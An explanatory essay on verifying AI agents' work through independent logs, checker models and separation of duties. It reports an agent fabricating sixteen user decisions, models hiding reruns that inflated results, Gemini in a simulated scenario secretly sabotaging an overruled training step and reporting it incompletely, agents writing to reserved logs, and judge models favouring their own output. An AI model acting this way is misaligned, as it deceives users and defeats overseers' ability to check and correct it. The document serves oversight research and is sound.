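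The study's comparisons between models are unreliable because each model's sessions were a different, non-random sample. Suppose two models each bypass a mandatory review in 5% of the sessions that have one. If 60% of one model's sessions have a mandatory review and only 10% of the other's do, their overall rates will be 3% and 0.5%, so the first will look six times worse although they behave identically. Something like this may have happened in the study, where one user's sessions accounted for almost half of the severe cases of weakened review, possibly because that user had set explicit review rules. A fair comparison would give every model the same tasks.

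### Sixteen decisions the user never made

One of Transluce's examples is a clear case of fabrication. A user started a planning process in which the agent was supposed to ask the user questions and save the answers in a file that later agents would treat as settled. But the tool for asking questions was broken. All sixteen calls returned a message saying that the user had answered, followed by a blank instead of an answer.

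After each blank, the agent named in its reasoning a specific choice that the user had supposedly made. It wrote these choices into the file, saved the file to the project's history and presented a summary of about a dozen decisions. When the user asked where the answers had come from, the agent admitted making them up.

One recorded decision was that the user wanted changes merged automatically where possible, but the reply in the transcript that should contain that choice is blank. A checker who only counted the calls would find sixteen questions and sixteen replies and might approve the file, so the checker has to read the outputs too.

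An honest mistake poorly explains the agent's claim, because a blank gives no reason to believe that any particular choice was made. The consequences were small because the agent's file was reversed after the user objected, and Transluce rated the case severe only because it was flagrant. If the user had not noticed, later agents would have built on the file, much as departments at Société Générale relied on forged documents that another department had already accepted.

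### Who writes and holds the log

The agent wrote the decisions file, but the software around it recorded the blank replies in the transcript, so the transcript could be used to show that the file was false. Checking a report against a log separates duties only if the agent cannot write, alter or withhold the relevant entries.

Some parts of a transcript are better evidence than others. If the agent writes "the tests pass" halfway through its work, that is no better evidence than the same sentence in its final report. The output of a script the agent wrote is also weak evidence, because the script could print "12 passed" without testing anything. The output of a test program that the agent cannot change is much stronger evidence.

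The stored record also needs protection from tampering. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents use a simple log file that malicious tools or add-ons can overwrite. The paper recommends letting only the software that runs the agent write to the log, and using storage that accepts new entries but prevents or reveals changes to old ones. Instructions alone don't protect the log. In some of the sessions Transluce studied, the rules reserved the execution log for independent agents, but the agent doing the work wrote entries in it anyway.

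A common way to reveal changes to a log is a hash chain, in which each entry carries a short code calculated from the one before. If someone changes an old entry, the codes that follow no longer match. A hash chain doesn't reveal entries that were false from the start or events that nobody recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 planted omissions and fabrications. A hash-chained log kept by the agent's own software flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

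A bank could have the computer that executes the agent's commands send a copy of each command and its output to storage run by another team. The code repository and the test server also keep their own logs, which the checker can compare with the transcript. If the transcript shows three uploads and the repository's log shows four, someone has to explain the difference.

Several organisations often share responsibility for these logs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build the logging and deployers protect it from tampering. Where several agents work together, the operator of the system coordinating them must keep their logs consistent. Under this division, the developer writes the software that records its own product's behaviour, so a bank using an agent for payments has good reason to keep a separate log.

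### Reports that leave out the important part

Even with a sound log, checking each sentence can miss a misleading report. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a method for training AI models, and gave each 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent method developed by humans, which neither model had seen. After an adjustment for speed, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable's technique brought no improvement.

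Both models' write-ups gave inflated results. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a high score by chance more likely. If a useless method's score varies randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Fable's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups also described their mechanisms in detail but barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

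Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue, so a checker could approve most of the sentences in them. A better test is to compare the number of training runs in the log with the number in the write-up. An honest mistake seems unlikely, because the transcripts show both models recognising that reruns would inflate their scores. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Still, Owen and Bye leave open whether the models were cheating, confused or behaving incoherently.

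*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026), a report published by Anthropic, describes a simulated case of deliberate concealment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro played the main research agent on a fictional team that planned to remove certain internal representations from a model during training. Gemini objected because it believed this would leave the model unable to say that it withdrew consent. The project lead overruled the objection.

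Gemini then found that the training job would use any local copy of the target file without comparing it with the approved version. It planted a file of the right shape filled with zeros. The job trained for three hours, removed nothing and finished normally. Gemini reported that the run had completed successfully with no operational errors, which was accurate but incomplete.

The project lead then asked whether the run had used the approved file, whether the summary had left out any local changes, and whether the team could treat the run as the one they had reviewed. Gemini disclosed the zeros. It later said the questions had left it "no room to lie by omission".

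The team could have discovered this without Gemini's cooperation by comparing the file the job loaded with the approved one, or by listing the files Gemini had created before the run. The job's own log recorded that the training had finished, but not whether it had used the right file.

Gemini interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. The other 11 models together hid an intervention once in 220 runs. The researchers had searched for situations that would produce failures, and Gemini remarked in 12 of its runs that the scenario might be a test. The results show that such concealment can happen, but not how often it would in real work.

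### Whether a confession counts as independent evidence

Gemini's answers suggest an easy check, asking the agent what it did wrong. OpenAI has worked on training models to confess their faults (Joglekar and colleagues, 2025). *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) cites that work as evidence that rewarding such reports can be effective.

In their own experiments, the researchers trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles 20 times, rewarding only correct answers and using the same procedure with different random choices. The finished models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. The researchers roughly halved this spread by penalising a model for drifting from its starting behaviour when it failed, though the model then solved somewhat fewer puzzles. Some other model families varied much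 less. A firm that replaces one version of a model with another should therefore test again how reliably the model admits failure, even if its scores on the work itself have not changed.

Models also make false confessions. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Meta's Llama 3.3 (70B) claimed four traits that nobody had trained it to have, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, compared with 0% to 2.5% for two Qwen models. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models also understated their harmful behaviour, and that there was almost no correlation between what they said they would do in a described situation and what they did. An agent may give better answers about work it has just finished, because it still has the evidence.

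Suppose 37% of reports contain a false claim. The agent confesses after 60% of those, and wrongly confesses after 5% of the sound ones. For 1,000 reports:

| | Report has a false claim | Report is sound | Share with a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent confesses | 222 | 32 | 87% |
| Agent does not confess | 148 | 598 | 20% |

With these figures, a confession is a strong reason to investigate. The lack of one is much less informative, because a fifth of reports without a confession still contain a false claim.

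A confession comes from the agent being checked, so it is not outside evidence. It can reveal a fabrication or omission that the agent can recognise, but it is unlikely to reveal an honest mistake, because an agent that misread a log will probably misread it again. Narrow questions, such as which tests ran after the last edit, may help with overconfidence, and a reviewer can check the answers against the transcript.

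After Iguchi confessed, regulators still had accountants verify every asset at Daiwa's branch. A user can likewise check the rest of an agent's work after it confesses to a fault. If the agent admits that it never opened last month's statements, somebody still has to check whether the upload worked.

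## Using a second AI system as the checker

Comparing an agent's report with its transcript takes time, so a user may give the job to another AI system. The user can give the two systems different permissions and evidence. It is harder to ensure that they make different mistakes, because developers train AI models in similar ways and on much of the same text.

### What the checker shares with the worker

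Suppose a coding agent has written the margin program from the earlier example, and the user wants a reviewer. There are five obvious candidates:

| Reviewer | Training shared with the agent | Incentives |
|---|---|---|
| The same model in a fresh session | All of it | The same, because they come from training |
| Another model from the same developer | Usually a lot | Similar |
| A model from another developer | Much of the same public text | Set by another company, often for similar tasks |
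| A conventional program | None | None, though its author has some |
| A person | None, though the agent learned from people's writing | Pay, reputation and the risk of dismissal |

A reviewer's instructions and evidence depend on what the user provides. If the request doesn't say what to do when a price is missing, every reviewer has to guess, and so does anyone writing a conventional checking program. If the reviewer sees only the agent's own report, even a careful person must rely on evidence from the party being checked, like the Allfirst clerks who received Rusnak's faxes.

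### Do models favour their own work?

A model shows self-preference if it rates its own output more favourably than the output deserves. This is hard to measure because a model that ranks its own answer first may be right.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, dealt with this by comparing different judges' views of the same answer. Eight models each answered 620 clinical questions from US doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told who had written them. For each answer, the researchers calculated:

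self-preference = average rank from the other seven models − rank from the model that wrote it

Rank 1 is best, so a positive result means that a model ranked its own answer more favourably than the other models did. All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. The table shows four of them, with approximate ranks calculated from the study's win rates and overall averages.

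| Model | Average rank it gave its own answers | Average rank from the other seven | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.3 |

Claude Opus 5's figure looks modest, but the model could hardly have gained more than one place because the other models already ranked its answers second on average.

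The models still favoured their own answers when the authors' names were hidden. When the researchers revealed the names for 200 of the questions, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. The models may favour a style of writing or a kind of evidence that they would use themselves. Doctors had not finished their own blind review of the answers, so the study does not show whose rankings were closer to expert opinion.

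In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models judged sets of story constraints that they or other models had picked from a shared list. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had picked a set. They scored a set higher when it was labelled as their own, whether or not the label was true. Hiding names is therefore still worthwhile, since it takes almost no effort, but it leaves the style of the text visible.

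Clear pass-or-fail criteria don't solve the problem either. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked 12 models whether pieces of code would pass particular tests, then compared their verdicts with the real results. When code had failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly predict a pass for its own code as for an unrelated model's. For ten of the other 11 judges, the ratio was between 0.8 and 2.2. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, at 97%, so it made few mistakes overall.

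The cause may be a misunderstanding that lies behind both the code and the verdict, as can happen with code and tests, rather than favouritism. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by repeating four earlier studies with an extra comparison. Where a judge had given a wrong or inferior answer, they replaced that answer with another model's equally poor answer to the same question. If the judge rated the substitute just as highly, its own authorship could not explain the rating.

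About half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant after this correction. In a reading test, for example, Llama 4 Scout had given its own wrong answers an average 35% chance of being the better answer, only 6.5 percentage points more than it gave the substitutes. Some self-preference remained, but much of what the earlier studies had measured was the judge's difficulty with hard questions.

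Favouritism and a shared misunderstanding can both lead the checker to approve bad work, but the remedies differ. Hiding the author's name may reduce favouritism. Catching a shared misunderstanding requires a checker that understands the task differently, or evidence that contradicts the mistake.

### What a fresh session changes

When Konstantinou and colleagues had models write tests in a fresh session, without the faulty code, the tests caught 25% of faults instead of 14%, although a fresh session doesn't change the model's training.

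*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models that answered questions about medical images, then checked answers in fresh sessions. On average, they accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. Each model also checked wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. After adjusting for some models being more lenient and some errors being more convincing, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high for all six models when the answer was their own. At the low end of that range, a model that accepted half of another model's wrong answers would accept about 70% of its own comparable ones.

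The researchers then hid the wrong answer and asked the model to solve the problem again. In 79% of cases, it gave the same wrong answer or a compatible one. If a user asks a fresh session to redo a calculation and gets the same result, that may therefore be very little evidence that the result is correct.

Turning the answer into a narrow question about the image worked better. One session identified a visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative, another examined the image for that detail without seeing either answer, and a third decided which answer the observation supported. This reduced wrongful acceptance by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that judged without seeing the answer. The procedure resembles the advice to write down what would settle a discrepancy before asking the trader about it.

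### Knight and Leveson's 27 programmers

Long before AI could write programs, engineers asked whether separate authors make different mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system uses the result that most versions produce. If only one version is wrong, its result is discarded.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, as Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) recount in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They had 27 programmers at two universities each write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, working from the same specification without communicating. When the researchers ran the programs on a million random inputs, the programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their errors were unrelated.

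*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes this to programmers reading ambiguous rules the same way, choosing similar designs and reasoning similarly, all of which they can do without talking to each other.

Ron and his colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language. Forty-eight of the programs passed an entry test of 200 cases. On a million further inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been unrelated. Many made the same mistake. The task called for the smallest circle enclosing three points, but they calculated the circle passing through all three, which can be larger.

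Using different agent software made programs only slightly less likely to fail on the same inputs. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs written with the same agent software and 55% of pairs written with different software.

Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one very bad program accounted for 10,469 failures, more than half of the total, while the other 47 averaged about 173 each. Much of the gain therefore came from outvoting that one program. Voting helped less when programs shared a mistake, and some groups of three still failed 419 times.

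### Errors shared across developers

A model from another company may make the same mistakes as the model it checks, so it may not be as independent as an outside auditor. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined questions that both models in a pair had got wrong. On one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed among the three wrong options. On another set, answered by 349 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for guessing.

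Being from the same company raised this agreement by only about two to seven percentage points, after controlling for the models' other features. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that all nine AI judges they tested tended to give higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, one Qwen model, working without an answer key, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's. In a multiple-choice version with known answers, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%, so the judge had ranked them in the wrong order. The researchers also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

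Studies of newer models in 2026 found the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. Hossain and colleagues convert a correlation like this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

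effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 provide about as much statistical information as 1.4 independent judges. Leading models from different developers were about as correlated with one another (0.42) as three Gemini models were (0.40).

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the same formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. Together, the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the models were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time.

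Hard questions explain little of why the models fail together, at least when difficulty is measured by how much people disagree about a question. Kohli grouped the questions by this measure and found that it explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

Using a different type of AI system as the checker may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of language models were correlated with those of decision models, a different kind of AI judge.

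### When a second model is worth adding

A second model is less useful when its errors correlate with the first model's, but it can still help. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) compared several ways of reviewing 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, which contained 150 planted errors. According to Song's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 had written them.

| Two reviews | Planted errors found |
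|---|---|
| Claude in the original session, twice | 53 (35%) |
| Claude in two fresh sessions | 64 (43%) |
| Claude in a fresh session and GPT-5.4 | 85 (57%) |

The mixed pair did best because GPT-5.4 found 29 errors that Claude had missed. If their misses had been unrelated, the pair would have found about 96 errors. It found fewer, so the two models missed the same errors more often than chance would predict.

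The table slightly overstates how well the mixed pair did, because its 57% was the best result among several possible pairings, which ranged from 45% to 57%. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well, and the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-5.4 may therefore have helped because it was a good reviewer, not only because it was a different model. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, offered no clear advantage over having Claude review its own work.

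A reviewer model from another developer also makes mistakes of its own. Song traced about 9% of the other models' false alarms to gaps in their knowledge. In most of these cases, the reviewer flagged a feature or tool as nonexistent when it might only have been unfamiliar to the model.

How the user combines the verdicts matters as much as which models give them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that, for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer. But a majority vote was right on only 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. When models were wrong, they usually chose the same wrong answer, so the vote often rejected the one model that was right.

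A back office leaves a disputed trade unconfirmed until the other bank replies, rather than putting it to a vote. A user can likewise treat disagreement between two models as a reason to look for outside evidence. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that disagreement from a model of another family was a reliable sign of error, though the signal weakened as the checker's advantage over the worker shrank. Agreement deserves less weight, because both models may have made the same mistake.

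### Conventional programs and people

A conventional program can supply evidence that a model's opinion cannot. It can test the margin program by running it on last month's positions and comparing the results with the clearing member's statements. A persuasive explanation doesn't affect the outcome of this test. But a conventional program checks only what its author thought of, and it cannot interpret what it finds.

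In their coding experiment, Gabor and colleagues used a simple program to detect any change to the test files. It flagged Google's Gemini CLI, which had deleted test files after passing the tests in 3.4% of the clear puzzles. The program could detect the deletions, but the researchers had to judge whether they were reward hacking. They decided not to count them, because they thought the agent had probably learned to tidy up after itself.

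People share errors too, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did. Kohli puts the effective number of human judges at between 4.0 and 5.8 on three sets of questions, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. That comparison favours people, because the answers counted as right were the majority view among people. Still, a person who knows the business can ask a question that the request left out, such as what happens when the exchange is closed. People are slower and more expensive than models, so it makes sense to send them the disagreements and the decisions with the largest consequences.

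### Models that help build their own tests

Song's experiment also shows how a model can end up both producing the work and checking it. According to the logs, Claude wrote the material, planted the errors and carried out the same-model reviews. A Claude session also copied those reviews into the results files without keeping the raw output. When Song audited one set of files, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had created the files. Song could not confirm that these descriptions came from real reviews and excluded that set.

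The record did not show whether there was any deceit. The reviews by GPT-5.4 and the Gemini models were easier to check because each had its own timestamp and the name of the model requested.

A developer who uses a model to write or debug the model's own evaluations takes a similar risk. Suppose the grader wrongly accepts answers that treat a missing price as zero. If the model makes the same assumption, it won't correct the grader, and its score will be too high. The developer can reduce this risk with the precautions suggested for the margin program, such as first testing the grader on a deliberately broken program.

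Letting a model mark its own answers can also change its score noticeably. On a set of medical conversations, Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 rated itself about four points higher than a panel of models did, and that self-preference could shift a model's score by up to ten points. Using an older model as the judge is not necessarily safer, because Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones. Without an answer key, a judge marks a better model's correct answer wrong whenever the answer relies on information the judge lacks.

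### How far the comparison with staff goes

Much of the method for dividing duties among staff also works for AI systems. A user can let one account edit code and another approve it, and role-based software can enforce the rule as it does for employees. The user should also choose the checker and write its instructions, rather than leave this to the system being checked. In Duflo's study, auditors chosen and paid by the plants they audited often underreported pollution.

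Separating duties is much cheaper with AI. Dixon had to hire clerks to divide Crundwell's work, but a user can start four sessions for the cost of running them. A checker in a blank session has no obligation to the worker and has not seen its explanation. It stays independent only if the user keeps the session blank. If the worker and checker share a file of notes, the checker may start with the worker's account of what happened.

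Fresh sessions vary by chance, and in Song's experiment two of Claude's reviews shared on average only 52% of their findings. But four sessions are still less independent than four people, because a gap in the model's training affects every session. Clerks who learned from the same manual also have different experiences, so one of them may remember a case that the manual left out.

Unlike a new clerk, a new session of the same model has the same habits as the last one. Rotation therefore requires the user to change the model and then test the replacement with planted faults, because the old model's test results don't apply to it.

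Mandatory leave has no close equivalent either. A user can suspend an agent's account and have another system continue from the official records. That might reveal a scheduled job that the agent had been correcting by hand, but it would not reveal a mistake in finished code, which needs no daily attention.

The incentives of pay and career are even harder to reproduce in an AI checker. A clerk who approves false trades may lose a job, and an auditor may lose a licence. An AI checker's behaviour comes mainly from its training and instructions, so cutting the fee for a poor review does not improve the next one. The user can only change the instructions or replace the system. A person at the firm is still accountable for choosing the checker, and can be asked how many planted faults it missed and how many of those the worker also missed.
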